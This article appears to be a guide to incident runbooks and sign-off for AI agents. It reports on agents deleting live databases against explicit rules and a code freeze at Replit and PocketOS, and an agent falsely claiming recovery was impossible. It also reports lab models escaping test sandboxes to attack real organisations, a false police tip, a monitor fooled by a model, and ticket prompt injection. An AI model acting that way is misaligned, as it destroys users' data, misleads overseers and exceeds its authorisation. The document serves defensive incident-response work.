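| No trigger for wrong refunds that cause no errors | Add the returns check and the three-hourly review | Payments manager | Plant wrong refunds in a test copy |
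| "Disable the agent" is ambiguous | Give the exact command that disables the refund tool | On-call engineer | Have a colleague run it from the text alone |
| Timeouts can cause repeated refunds | Reuse the key on retries; require approval for a second refund on an order | On-call engineer | Delay the provider's replies in the test copy |
| Ticket text can redirect refunds | Allow refunds only on the order attached to the ticket | Security engineer | Submit tickets with hidden instructions |
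| Staff might delete evidence | Add the evidence list before any restart | Security engineer | Ask the night shift to collect everything on it |
| Two of six engineers can't stop the agent, and the owner must approve | Add the emergency switch and let on-call staff use it alone | Agent's owner | Run a drill with one of those two engineers |
| The night shift can't keep up | Add the customer message and call in day staff | Night-shift leader | Process 20 test refunds by hand and time them |

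In its handbook for exercise planners, CISA (2023) schedules a meeting between the draft and final after-action reports, where owners can object to an edit or a deadline. Teams easily neglect these edits when no one owns them. D'Antonio and Xie (2025), in *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*, followed an eight-person engineering team through 232 incident tickets. The team expected its on-call engineers to update runbooks after incidents, but it didn't enforce this and gave the work low priority. In seven of the first eight weeks, there were fewer runbook edits than tickets. Some tickets needed no edit and one incident could produce several, so these counts measure neglect only roughly. The shop enforces its edits by withholding the signature until each one passes its retest.

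### What the discussion assumed and the drill measured

At the tabletop, the participants guessed that they could contain a failure in 20 minutes, which would put the exposure at $540. Nobody had timed this, so the shop runs a drill at night in a test copy of the system. The engineer running it is one of the two who previously lacked permission. Pan insists that the person who would be paged carry out the drill, because a test by the agent's builders shows only that the builders can follow the runbook.

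| Step | Guess at the tabletop | First drill | Second drill |
|---|---|---|---|
| The check raises the alarm | 10 min | 10 min | 10 min |
| The engineer answers | 2 min | 5 min | 5 min |
| She opens the runbook and confirms that refunds are wrong | 5 min | 25 min | 15 min |
| She disables the tool and confirms that refunds have stopped | 3 min | 10 min | 5 min |
| Total | 20 min | 50 min | 35 min |
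| Exposure | $540 | $1,350 | $945 |

The first drill exceeds the signed limit of $1,000. The order records won't open on the engineer's phone, so she has to find her laptop. After she uses the switch, refunds already in a queue keep going out until she works out how to hold them. The team adds details of the five suspicious orders to the alarm message and changes the switch so that it also holds the queue. In the second drill, containment takes 35 minutes. At 120 an hour, the agent issues 70 refunds in that time. If 30% are wrong, 21 refunds of $45 go to customers who weren't owed them, for a total of $945, which is just under the limit.

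The margin is small for every input, as the next table shows by changing one at a time.

| Input | Value used | Exposure reaches $1,000 at | How to find the real value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions per hour | 120 | 127 | Forecast before launch, logs afterwards |
| Share wrong | 30% | about 32% | Run faulty versions of the agent on old tickets with known answers |
| Loss per wrong action | $45 | about $48 | Past refunds, less any money recovered |
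| Time to containment | 35 minutes | 37 minutes | Timed drill |

All four values were assumptions during the discussion. A drill is the only good way to measure the time to containment before launch, and Dehghantanha proposes that time as a standard measure of agent security. The drill doesn't measure the share of refunds that are wrong, because the organisers choose that share when they plant the failure. The shop can improve its estimate of the share by testing faulty versions of the agent, but an unforeseen failure could still be worse. The shop could remove the uncertainty about volume by programming the payments tool to refuse more than 120 refunds an hour.

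A test copy can also behave differently from the real system. According to *Idempotency* (2024), the payments company Checkout.com kept idempotency keys for 24 hours in production but only 120 seconds in its test environment. A team that retried a refund after three minutes in a drill would have created a duplicate that the live system would have prevented. The drill should also include recovery, the part of the plan that mattered most after the database deletions at Replit and PocketOS.

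### The sign-off record

The edits have passed their retests and the exposure is under the limit, so the shop can sign the following record.

| Entry | What the shop records |
|---|---|
| Model version | The provider's dated version name rather than an alias, plus the agent's results on 200 old tickets |
| Instruction version | Version 17, with the full text |
| Tool list and definitions | Read ticket, look up order, issue refund and reply to customer, with the exact text the model receives for each |
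| Permissions | One refund per order without approval, up to $150, and only on the order attached to the ticket |
| Harness and runbook | Version numbers, retry settings and the date of the last permission check |
| Measured times | 10 minutes to the alarm, 5 to answer, 15 to confirm and 5 to stop: 35 in total |
| Accepted risks | A loss of up to $1,000 in one failure; a slow failure that the three-hourly review misses; 480 customers waiting after five hours |
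| Signatories | The agent's owner, the payments manager, the head of the on-call rota and the security engineer, each with name and date |

By signing, the payments manager accepts the possible loss and the agent's owner accepts the backlog. The head of the on-call rota confirms that the engineers can carry out the steps, and the security engineer confirms the permissions and the evidence list. Stripe recommends a restricted key with only the permissions a task needs. With such a key, the provider enforces the limits in the permissions entry, whereas a limit written only into the agent's instructions depends on the model following it.

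The record contains the full text of the tool definitions because small changes in wording can matter. Liu and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key for retrying a request and mentioned a second, invalid one. The model reused the valid key in 39 of 40 trials when they described the invalid one as an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when they called it a "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models made no mistakes with either wording. The experiment covered only four software tasks and phrases chosen by the researchers, so it doesn't show how often a real definition would cause this problem. Still, a record listing only the tools' names could miss a change that affects how an agent spends money.

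Liu and colleagues also found that the model names in OpenAI's replies matched the ones they had requested, but nothing in the replies could show whether the underlying model had stayed the same. Because the model entry can't establish this either, the shop keeps the results on the 200 old tickets. If the agent later scores very differently on them, the shop has a reason to investigate even if the version name hasn't changed.

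Finally, the record lists the events that end its validity:

- The provider changes or retires the model version.
- Anyone changes the instructions, the harness, or a tool's definition or permissions.
- Volume reaches 127 refunds an hour, or the average refund reaches $48.
- A drill or a real incident takes 37 minutes or more to contain.
- Someone joins the on-call rota without the permission to use the emergency switch.
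- A signatory leaves the job, or 90 days pass.

The numerical conditions come from the formula. A model update, such as OpenAI's change to GPT-4o in April 2025, can raise the share of wrong actions, and a tool change can alter any of the four inputs.

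## Deleted databases at Replit and PocketOS

The refund shop's drill measured how quickly staff could stop an agent. A faster stop would have made little difference at Replit in July 2025 or at PocketOS in April 2026, where coding agents deleted live business data before their users knew anything was wrong. Both users got the data back, but one had to ignore the agent's advice and the other waited about two days.

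### Replit: the rollback that supposedly didn't exist

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies. In July 2025 he was building an app on Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code from plain-language requests. On 17 July, his eighth day, he posted that the agent had been covering up bugs with fake data and reports, according to a TechTarget timeline. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, which meant the agent was not supposed to change anything. SaaStr says that he warned the agent eleven times in capital letters and that it kept changing code anyway. Tom's Hardware reported that on day nine Lemkin discovered the agent had deleted a live company database.

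The freeze existed only as text in a conversation, and SaaStr says Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze. Lemkin's team also hadn't realised that development work and the live app shared a single database.

The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed all versions of the database and that he couldn't roll back. He seems to have believed it at first, although The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that covered "any database changes". Accounts differ slightly on how he recovered the data. Fortune (2025) reported that he did it manually, while the engineer Jack Vanlightly wrote that Lemkin ran the rollback against the agent's advice.

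Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable. According to Fortune, he announced automatic separation of development and production databases, a better rollback system, and a planning-only mode in which users can work with the agent without risking live code.

A tabletop exercise could have found much of this in advance. Participants who asked who could delete the live data would have learned that the agent could, because the only safeguard was an instruction. They could also have checked the guide for a way to recover the data and found the rollback. According to the guide, a rollback affected the "entire development environment" and discarded every change made since the checkpoint. A careful reader might have wondered whether it would restore live customer records and how much recent work would be lost.

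The only way to answer that was a restore drill, in which people delete an expendable copy of the data and follow the runbook to restore it. If Lemkin had restored the database once the week before, he would have had good reason to disbelieve the agent.

### PocketOS: nine seconds to delete, two days to recover

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and vehicle records. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the company's data loss to 24 April 2026. Its founder, Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. He was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when a credential didn't match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the unit of storage that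 holds a database, at the company's hosting provider, Railway.

To do that, the agent needed an API token, a string that works like a password for software. It found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he didn't know that it could also delete volumes. The agent sent one request, and nine seconds later the production database was gone. The project's rules prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless a user asked for them.

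The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. He restored it, but on Saturday morning rental customers arrived to collect cars, and his clients had no record of their reservations. He spent the day helping his clients rebuild the bookings from Stripe payments, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

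On Sunday, Crane announced that Railway had restored the data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported for ABC News that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said the restoration took 30 minutes. They were counting from when Cooper got involved. The
 data was restored about two days after the deletion, and nearly all of that time was spent finding out whether anyone could recover it. Crane had tagged Cooper publicly within ten minutes. Crane's post quotes a reply from Cooper but also complains that Cooper hadn't responded publicly.

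The exposure formula from the refund example would miss almost all of this loss, because it covers only the period before containment. A runbook for an agent that can delete data therefore needs a separate figure for recovery time, measured from when staff discover the loss.

### What Crane and Railway disagree about

Neither side disputes the request, the token or the lack of any delay. They disagree about how much protection Railway had offered.

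Crane wrote, incorrectly, that every Railway token had full power over everything. Railway's reply, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, lists narrower kinds, including tokens for a single workspace or project. The token in Crane's file covered his whole account. Abdelwahab conceded that Railway's process didn't make the right choice obvious and that the easiest path gave too much access. A project token made for the production domains might still have been able to delete the production database, because project tokens limit where a key works more than what it can do.

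They also describe the backups differently. Crane said the backups were in the same volume as the data and were deleted with it, and Railway's documentation included the warning "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." Abdelwahab said the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" offsite for every customer. Either way, Crane could not see a recent backup and had no procedure for requesting one.

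Customers who lost data earlier that month had received discouraging answers from Railway. On 13 April, a customer trying to fix a storage conflict used the same API request and deleted the wrong volume (antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgres volume lost*). A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery window covered only deletions made through the dashboard. The next day, Railway's support bot told another customer that the company had no infrastructure-level snapshots beyond the backups customers set up themselves (mihaelgirotto01-ai (2026), in *Volume accidentally overwritten*). The offsite copies may not have covered those losses, or support may not have known the copies existed.

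If PocketOS had held a tabletop that week and asked Railway about recovery, it might well have received the same answer. Even if wrong, that answer would have given Crane a reason to keep his own copy elsewhere before anything was deleted. People who hear it after a deletion may give up on data that still exists.

Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token, and an old API endpoint that lacked the delay. Crane blamed Cursor, Railway and the design of the backups. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to API deletions and to the backups.

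| Question | What a tabletop could have found | What only a restore drill could have shown |
|---|---|---|
| Who can delete the database? | Anything that can read the file with the account-wide token, including the agent | That the dashboard shows no usable backups after an API deletion |
| Where is the backup? | In the same volume, with the newest other copy three months old | Whether anyone can actually restore from the copies that remain |
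| Who has restored it? | Possibly nobody, since Crane's account mentions no earlier test | How long a restore takes and how much recent data is missing |

The answers in the middle column depend on participants looking things up. Crane believed the token could only manage domains, so he would have confidently been wrong if a facilitator had asked him to answer from memory. The participants would have had to search the agent's files for tokens and check with Railway what each one allowed.

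### How to run a restore drill

A drill for a company in PocketOS's position could go like this:

1. In a separate account that can't reach production, an engineer sets up a database with the same backup settings and fills it with invented bookings.
2. She adds one marked booking, lets the scheduled backup run, and then adds another.
3. She deletes the database by the route the agent could use. At PocketOS that was the API, not the dashboard.
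4. A colleague from the on-call rota restores it, using only the runbook.
5. They record the time it took, look for the two marked bookings, count the rest, and check that the app runs on the restored data.

The drill needs a separate account because deleting things with an account-wide token could also destroy production data. The marked bookings show how much recent data a backup misses. If only the earlier one is restored, the backup works, but a real incident would erase everything entered since it ran. That could be up to 24 hours of bookings on Railway's daily schedule, or up to seven days on its weekly schedule.

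The count is there because a restore can succeed only partly. The Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes a case from July 2026 in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a production environment for a test one, and the backups saved only part of the data. A team that only checks whether the database starts could overlook the missing data.

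This drill tests the procedure but not the production backup. Railway's documentation says that customers can restore a volume backup only into the same project and environment. One customer learned of this restriction from a forum member after asking how to open a backup in a separate database (profchenzen). A team can get around it with a logical dump, a file of the database's contents that another database server can load. Each month, the team can load the previous night's dump into a test system without touching production. A later Railway guide recommends dumps for cases like Crane's, because Railway's volume backups don't protect against deletion of the volume.

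Each way of losing data also needs its own test. Some weeks after the PocketOS incident, another Railway customer lost an active business's bookings and financial records to a command run inside the database (docrocket-mad, in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*). The customer had read Abdelwahab's post and asked for the same disaster backups, but was told that those safeguards covered deletion of a volume and that Railway couldn't undo a command inside a working database. The customer replied that the post had arguably made Railway's protection sound broader than it was.

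| How the data disappears | What could bring it back on Railway |
|---|---|
| Someone deletes the volume | The 48-hour undo, or a logical dump stored elsewhere |
| Someone deletes tables inside the database | A volume backup, if the customer set one up, or a logical dump |
| A cloud provider deletes or blocks the account | A copy held with another company |

The failure in the last row is rarer, but it has happened. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) describes how a $124 billion fund would have lost everything it stored with Google Cloud if it hadn't kept a backup with a third party. The deletion also reached the fund's copies in several Google regions. In May 2026 Google Cloud blocked Railway's account and took Railway offline, less than a month after Railway restored PocketOS's data.

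### Why the agent's account is not evidence

The agent at Replit wrongly said that the data could not be recovered, and SaaStr says that this claim nearly prevented the recovery. At PocketOS, Crane asked the agent to explain itself, and it wrote what he called a confession. It said that it had guessed instead of checking, quoted the rules it had broken, and described deleting a volume as "the most destructive, irreversible action possible". Railway reversed the deletion two days later. The PocketOS agent's error was more understandable than the one at Replit, since Railway's API documentation also called the deletion permanent, but a runbook that relied on either agent would have led staff to stop trying to recover the data.

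A language model answers a question by producing text that fits the conversation so far. It can give a confident answer about whether the backups survived even if the agent hasn't queried them and the conversation contains nothing on the subject. It can quote the rules accurately because they are in the conversation, and this probably helped make the confession persuasive. Crane could check the rules against his own file, but not whether the agent had really "guessed", or what a guess would mean in a system of this kind.

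ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, based on an interview in which Crane shared his screen, warns that an agent's fluent explanation may have no causal connection to what it did, and recommends using session logs instead. ServiceNow sells software for controlling agents, and its claim that the model "didn't fail" is hard to reconcile with the agent breaking explicit rules. The warning about explanations still holds, and it may apply to the published history of the Replit incident, because SaaStr's statement that the agent "panicked" on seeing empty query results probably repeats the agent's own description.

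For each fact that staff need during recovery, the runbook can name a source that doesn't depend on the agent:

- The session log shows which commands the agent sent.
- The provider's event log shows what those commands deleted. Crane could still open the deletion event in Railway's dashboard weeks later.
- The provider's list of restore points shows what might be recoverable, and an attempted restore shows what is.
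- An outside record, such as the payments in Stripe, shows whether the restored data is complete.

The agent's answer can still help staff decide where to look, but the runbook should include a rule against abandoning a restore because an agent calls it impossible. As at the refund shop, staff should first stop the agent and copy the current state, because a rollback like Replit's discards newer work. The customer who lost the tables had taken such a copy before any restart and was trying to rebuild the records from it.

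### Permission failures

Many people who commented on the PocketOS incident thought it had little to do with runbooks. One commenter quoted by ServiceNow said the way to prevent it is to give the model no production keys. Crane argued that rules in a prompt are only advice, and that limits should be enforced through the tokens and the API. They are right that no written procedure can interrupt a deletion that takes nine seconds.

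Somebody has to notice an excess permission before the agent uses it, and a runbook walkthrough is one way to do that. The facilitator can go through every key the agent can read and ask for the most damaging single request each one allows. At PocketOS, a thorough search would have found the domain token, which Crane says he would never have stored if he had known what it could do. An automated scan for stored keys might have found the token faster, but someone would still have had to judge whether its powers were acceptable.

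Tighter permissions would also not have prevented some of these losses. The customer who deleted the wrong volume on 13 April was managing their own database, and may well have needed the right to delete volumes. The Australian fund did nothing wrong. In such cases, recovery is the only protection. But if Crane had restored the database and left the token in its file, the agent could have deleted the database again, so the runbook should have staff revoke the token before they restore anything.

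Railway's new 48-hour delay needs both kinds of check. It gives customers time to undo a deletion, but only if someone notices. Crane noticed within minutes. If a deletion happened on Friday afternoon and nobody looked until Monday morning, the 48 hours would already have passed, so the team needs an alarm that reaches someone at the weekend. It should also find out whether the agent's key can cut the delay short.

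Before signing, the team can ask for separate evidence of prevention and recovery. For prevention, an engineer uses the agent's own key to try to delete an expendable volume that the key shouldn't be able to touch, and records that the provider refused. For recovery, the record lists the date of the last restore drill, who ran it, how long it took, and how old the newest restored booking was.

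## Laboratory agents that left their test environments, and the federal practices that followed

Crane noticed within minutes that his database was gone, but months passed before anyone noticed that Anthropic's models had broken into three real organisations during tests that the company's staff believed were offline. Anthropic disclosed the incidents in July 2026, and other AI laboratories have disclosed similar ones. In October, three US agencies published practices for preventing and handling such incidents. Much like a runbook and its sign-off, the practices cover who approves a run, how staff stop it, and what they check before restarting it.

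### Tests that were supposed to be offline

Before releasing a model, Anthropic measures how well the model can attack computer systems, to help it design suitable safeguards. In one kind of test, a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to break into a machine on a test network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic runs these tests without the filters that block such attacks in its released models. Outside companies build some of the test environments. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), all three incidents involved an environment from one of these companies, Irregular.

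Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. The machines did have access, because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the setup. The models found real systems online and mostly treated them as part of the exercise. In the most serious incident, a model obtained credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another, a model published a harmful software package, and 15 real systems ran it.

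The tests depended on several things that someone could have checked beforehand.

| What the tests depended on | What was true | Who could have checked |
|---|---|---|
| The machines had no internet access | The connection was open | Either company, by trying to open a public web page from a test machine |
| The models knew which systems they could attack | The instructions set no limits on where to look | Whoever wrote the instructions, by listing the permitted targets |
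| The fictional target didn't exist | In one test, a real company's website used the same name | Irregular, which chose the name, by searching for it |
| Someone would notice a run going wrong | Anthropic mostly reviewed a sample of records after the runs had ended | Anthropic, by asking who was watching each run |

Anthropic acknowledged that both companies could have tested every internet path in advance and reviewed the records more thoroughly. It also said that live monitoring would have exposed the problem sooner. The first check in the table takes about a minute, but when two companies share an environment, each can easily assume that the other has done it. A tabletop exercise with both companies present could have exposed that assumption if the facilitator had asked who last confirmed that the machines were offline and insisted on seeing a dated test result.

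### Months without an alarm

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic checked its own records only because of this incident. It began the review two days later, found signs of internet access, and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By 24 July it had identified three incidents among 141,006 runs, the earliest from April. On 27 July it notified Irregular and began contacting the affected organisations. The first two it reached hadn't detected anything.

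Anthropic stopped the tests within a day of starting to look and identified the incidents a day later, but the earliest incident had gone unnoticed for up to 114 days. A tabletop exercise that opened with an employee finding a suspicious record would have rehearsed the response, which already worked. To test detection, a facilitator would have had to start with a model already online and no alarm, and ask how anyone would notice.

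Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, disclosed a fourth incident that the July search had missed. It dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had used an AI agent to search for relevant records, and the search missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff found these tests in August while assembling records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million records and found no further cases as serious. The first search might have been complete if Anthropic had already kept an up-to-date list of every test environment and its network settings.

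Anthropic put the active work in each run at roughly 10 to 34 hours, so a person alerted in the first hour would have had time to end the run before most of the work was done. Speed was a bigger obstacle at PocketOS, where the agent needed nine seconds.

In its September assessment, Anthropic also corrected its July explanation. It had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure because the models kept describing the internet as simulated. It now concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It also said that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on their own statements, which is the same mistake as treating the PocketOS agent's confession as an explanation.

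To test the models' statements, Anthropic restarted the recorded runs at various points and changed the evidence the model saw. Claude Mythos 5, which had published the package, stopped only when the evidence of a real target was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had originally recognised that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway. In the reruns, it attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An unreleased research model had stopped by itself during the original incident, but it continued in most of the reruns. People who write runbooks therefore can't rely on an agent to stop when it discovers a mistake in its set-up.

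### Delays at other laboratories

An executive at the security company Mitiga collected other cases in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. He counted roughly 30 cases that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, all involving unauthorised actions during training or evaluation. In about half, the actions reached an outside party. He believes the true number of cases is above 80, based on his own tally. He gives no details of Meta's cases. Google's Gemini breached three companies in May, and he says Google took about four months to confirm it.

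He also gives two shorter delays. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach, and Anthropic took 72 days to find a false tip that one of its models had sent to the Philadelphia police. He gives no dates for the Australian case, but the Philadelphia police published dates for theirs. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, the model submitted the tip on 18 July, Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, and the police heard on 7 October, so the 72 days leave out the nine between discovery and notice. @IT's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* dates Anthropic's notice to 8 October, the day the police say they met with the company.

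| Incident | Time until the company found it | Time until those affected heard |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first three, counting from the earliest | Up to 114 days | Up to 117 days, and longer for an organisation it couldn't reach at first |
| Anthropic's fourth | At least six months | At least six months |
| The false police tip | 72 days | 81 days |
| OpenAI and Australia | Not published in the article | 84 days |
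| Google and three companies | About four months to confirm | Not published in the article |

These delays matter because an outside organisation needs its own logs to find out what an agent did to it. TechRadar gives 90 days as a typical retention period. Under that policy, an organisation told of an incident after 84 days would have had six days left to save its records, and one told after four months would already have deleted them.

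The police tip did little harm because a spam filter caught it before it reached investigators. It came from a readiness failure much like the one in the cyber tests. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the tip while inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that Anthropic had prohibited the model from logging in, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but not from submitting forms. A list of prohibited actions lets the agent do anything its author forgot to include. A list of permitted actions would have been safer, and using a copy of the websites would have been safer still. In a separate test, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic told the same model to stop before the final submission, but it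 submitted real forms several times because it expected another confirmation page.

### What Anthropic paused, and what it required before resuming

Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and, for a shorter time, its own evaluations. For several weeks, it also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that the tests had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the environment. The company had spent the spring strengthening its security and had moved about 150 product engineers to that and related work, but this effort had overlooked evaluations, especially outside ones.

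Before restarting its internal cyber tests, Anthropic added a monitor that detects when a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access. The monitor blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved high-risk tests to stronger isolation and scanned the records of recent internal tests. The scan found several misconfigured environments that models had made use of, though none had led to a breach of an outside system.

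Outside evaluators who test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards now have to meet these conditions:

- Before every evaluation, they verify that the environment has no outside connection except to the model itself. A test that needs internet access requires a separate arrangement with Anthropic.
- Before the first run, they have the model look for ways out, under close supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second isolated environment.
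- They confirm that the task has a solution, because a model that can't reach its target often looks for another route.
- They state which targets and actions are permitted.
- They monitor each run continuously, and end it if the model goes outside the permitted scope.

Anthropic also wants evaluators to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which still applies if someone misconfigures the machine. The statement "You do not have internet access" would then be false, and would give the model a reason to treat real websites as fake.

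These conditions correct the failures in the table above, and evaluators can show evidence that they have met most of them. But the conditions covered cyber evaluations, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was sending forms to live websites in an ordinary web test. The Philadelphia police said that Anthropic ended that test after discovering the tip on 28 September, so the test had apparently remained in use during the summer's pauses. @IT reported that Anthropic published its findings about this and similar cases on 9 October, and that it turned off internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its safeguards and monitoring worked. A team that pauses one kind of run after an incident should therefore check its other runs for the same weakness, which in this case means checking any test that could reach a live website.

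The same day, the US administration told AI companies to notify those affected by their models and to fix the problems, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting.

### The ten federal practices

On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA issued guidance on incidents that occur while developers train or test "super intelligence" (SI), the US government's official name for artificial intelligence. The term doesn't mean that the systems are more intelligent than people. According to ExecutiveGov, an executive order directs agencies to use it in official communications, and Antipov gives the order's number as 14434.

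The National Law Review gives a detailed account of the ten voluntary practices, which the agencies arranged in five stages.

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Put technical controls in place. 2. Prepare the organisation and its staff |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Test the monitors and protect them from the agent |
| Respond | 5. Preserve and analyse evidence. 6. Stop the activity and repair the damage |
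| Recover | 7. Verify containment before resuming |
| Report | 8. Work with those affected. 9. Notify the government. 10. Share information publicly |

The practices concern "SI control incidents", the agencies' term for cases where an agent, without instruction, takes significant actions that compromise the rules or safeguards defining its task or keeping people in control. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become such an incident. The misconfigured environments that Anthropic found in August could probably count as near-misses.

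The definition also includes implicit rules. A narrower one might have excluded the attacks on real companies in Anthropic's cases, because Anthropic had told the models to break into something and hadn't told them which systems were off limits. The PocketOS deletion fits more easily because the agent broke a written rule against destructive commands.

Actions caused by prompt injection or by a flaw deliberately planted in the model count as instructed, even though the instruction came from an attacker. The hidden text in the refund shop's support ticket would therefore not cause a control incident. This rule helps investigators separate an agent's own departures from an outsider's attack, but on-call staff seldom know the cause when they have to act. The shop would disable the refund tool either way, so its runbook can have staff identify the cause afterwards.

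### Drills and approval before a run

The second practice includes severity scores, drills, independent auditors and a channel for outsiders to report problems. The first two organisations Anthropic reached in July had noticed nothing, so a reporting channel would not have helped Anthropic with them. A drill could have helped if it had tested detection.

A laboratory could run such a drill by setting up its own harmless server outside the test environment and deliberately opening a connection to it. A simple script would then stand in for the model and contact the server, with no warning to the people on watch. Observers would time the alarm, the shutdown, the call to the partner company, and the search for other runs with the same settings. Using a script avoids the risk that a capable model would find the opening and go further. The agencies have a similar concern. The Vanguard USA quotes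 their advice to use AI systems for testing controls only where out-of-scope actions couldn't harm critical systems.

The drill should continue until a person has acted on the alarm, because detecting an escape achieves little if the person alerted dismisses the warning. When Anthropic reviewed its training environments, it found that staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments in use for longer.

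The agencies also recommend a structured risk assessment before any training run, evaluation or deployment. According to The Vanguard USA, a run should start or resume only if senior leadership is satisfied with the level of risk. This resembles sign-off, but "satisfied" is a loose standard. A laboratory's leaders could record what they would not accept, such as any run without a monitor that can end it, just as the refund shop's managers could compare a drill result with a $1,000 limit.

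One assessment can cover several runs. Requiring a separate assessment for each run would be unworkable for a company with more than 141,000 runs in a single review. But any mistake in a shared assessment affects every run it covers. Four of the runs in Anthropic's July disclosure attacked the same organisation because they used the same test with the same open connection. A sensible complement is Anthropic's rule that outside evaluators must verify the network settings before each evaluation. Leaders can assess the risk once for a group of similar runs, and a script can confirm each time that the facts behind their decision are still true.

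### Checks before a restart

The seventh practice is the most useful for someone who signs runbooks. AWS's template calls for conditions for returning to automated operation, and the agencies describe what those conditions could include. The checks in the table come from the National Law Review's account, and the evidence in the right-hand column is illustrative.

| Check before restart | Evidence a signer could ask for |
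|---|---|
| Rebuild the system from verified copies of the model, harness code, software packages and tool settings | A comparison showing that each version matches the approved one |
| Fix or report any weakness that the agent exploited | A repeat of the same action, with a record of the refusal |
| Confirm that monitors, logs, network limits, permissions and shutdown all work | The result of deliberately triggering each one |
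| Confirm that the new controls would have caught the incident | A replay of the recorded incident, with the time of the alarm |
| Record the decision and the remaining risk | A name, a date and a list of what could still go wrong |

Rebuilding the environment comes first because an agent may have changed it, for example by leaving itself another way in, and returning the model to an earlier version wouldn't undo that. Staff can easily neglect to check the shutdown mechanism when it worked during the incident, but they may have altered permissions or replaced keys since then.

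In its September assessment, Anthropic tested its monitors by replaying its three main incidents. The new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, and the filters in one of its released models would have blocked all three. But another new monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's persuasive insistence that its environment was simulated. Without the replay, Anthropic might have relied on that monitor to catch such cases.

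Because a replay covers only an incident that has already happened, Anthropic also built new tests, including a capture-the-flag task that has no solution within the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of these trials, and two newer models did so in about 30%. Anthropic is unsure how well the simulation predicts behaviour on real systems. Even so, 30% is too high for a signer to accept a newer model as the fix without also repairing the environment.

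Incidents during training need an extra precaution, because the model learns from what happens. The agencies ask developers to avoid reinforcing the unwanted behaviour, or teaching the model to hide it, while they recover. Anthropic took a similar precaution in February, before the practices existed, when it noticed that a model in training was finding ways to get rewards it hadn't earned. It returned the model to its state three days earlier and changed the tasks before continuing.

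The record of remaining risk corresponds to the "accepted risks" entry in the refund shop's sign-off. It helps keep people from taking a restart to mean that the problem is solved. After the August measures, for example, an honest entry for Anthropic would have included the risk of other tests still reaching the internet by mistake.

### Deployers and outside victims

The practices are meant for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, especially unreleased ones with reduced safeguards. The agencies say the practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. A shop with a refund agent could use the restart checks almost unchanged, but it has no model weights to preserve and usually can't inspect the model's reasoning.

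In TechRadar, the Mitiga executive objects that the document isn't written for the organisations these agents harmed, because they weren't training or evaluating any agents at the time. Under the eighth practice, laboratories should notify everyone affected and share timelines and records with them, but it doesn't cover what the recipients should do next. They may themselves have to revoke access the agent obtained, since under the practices a laboratory should revoke only the credentials it controls.

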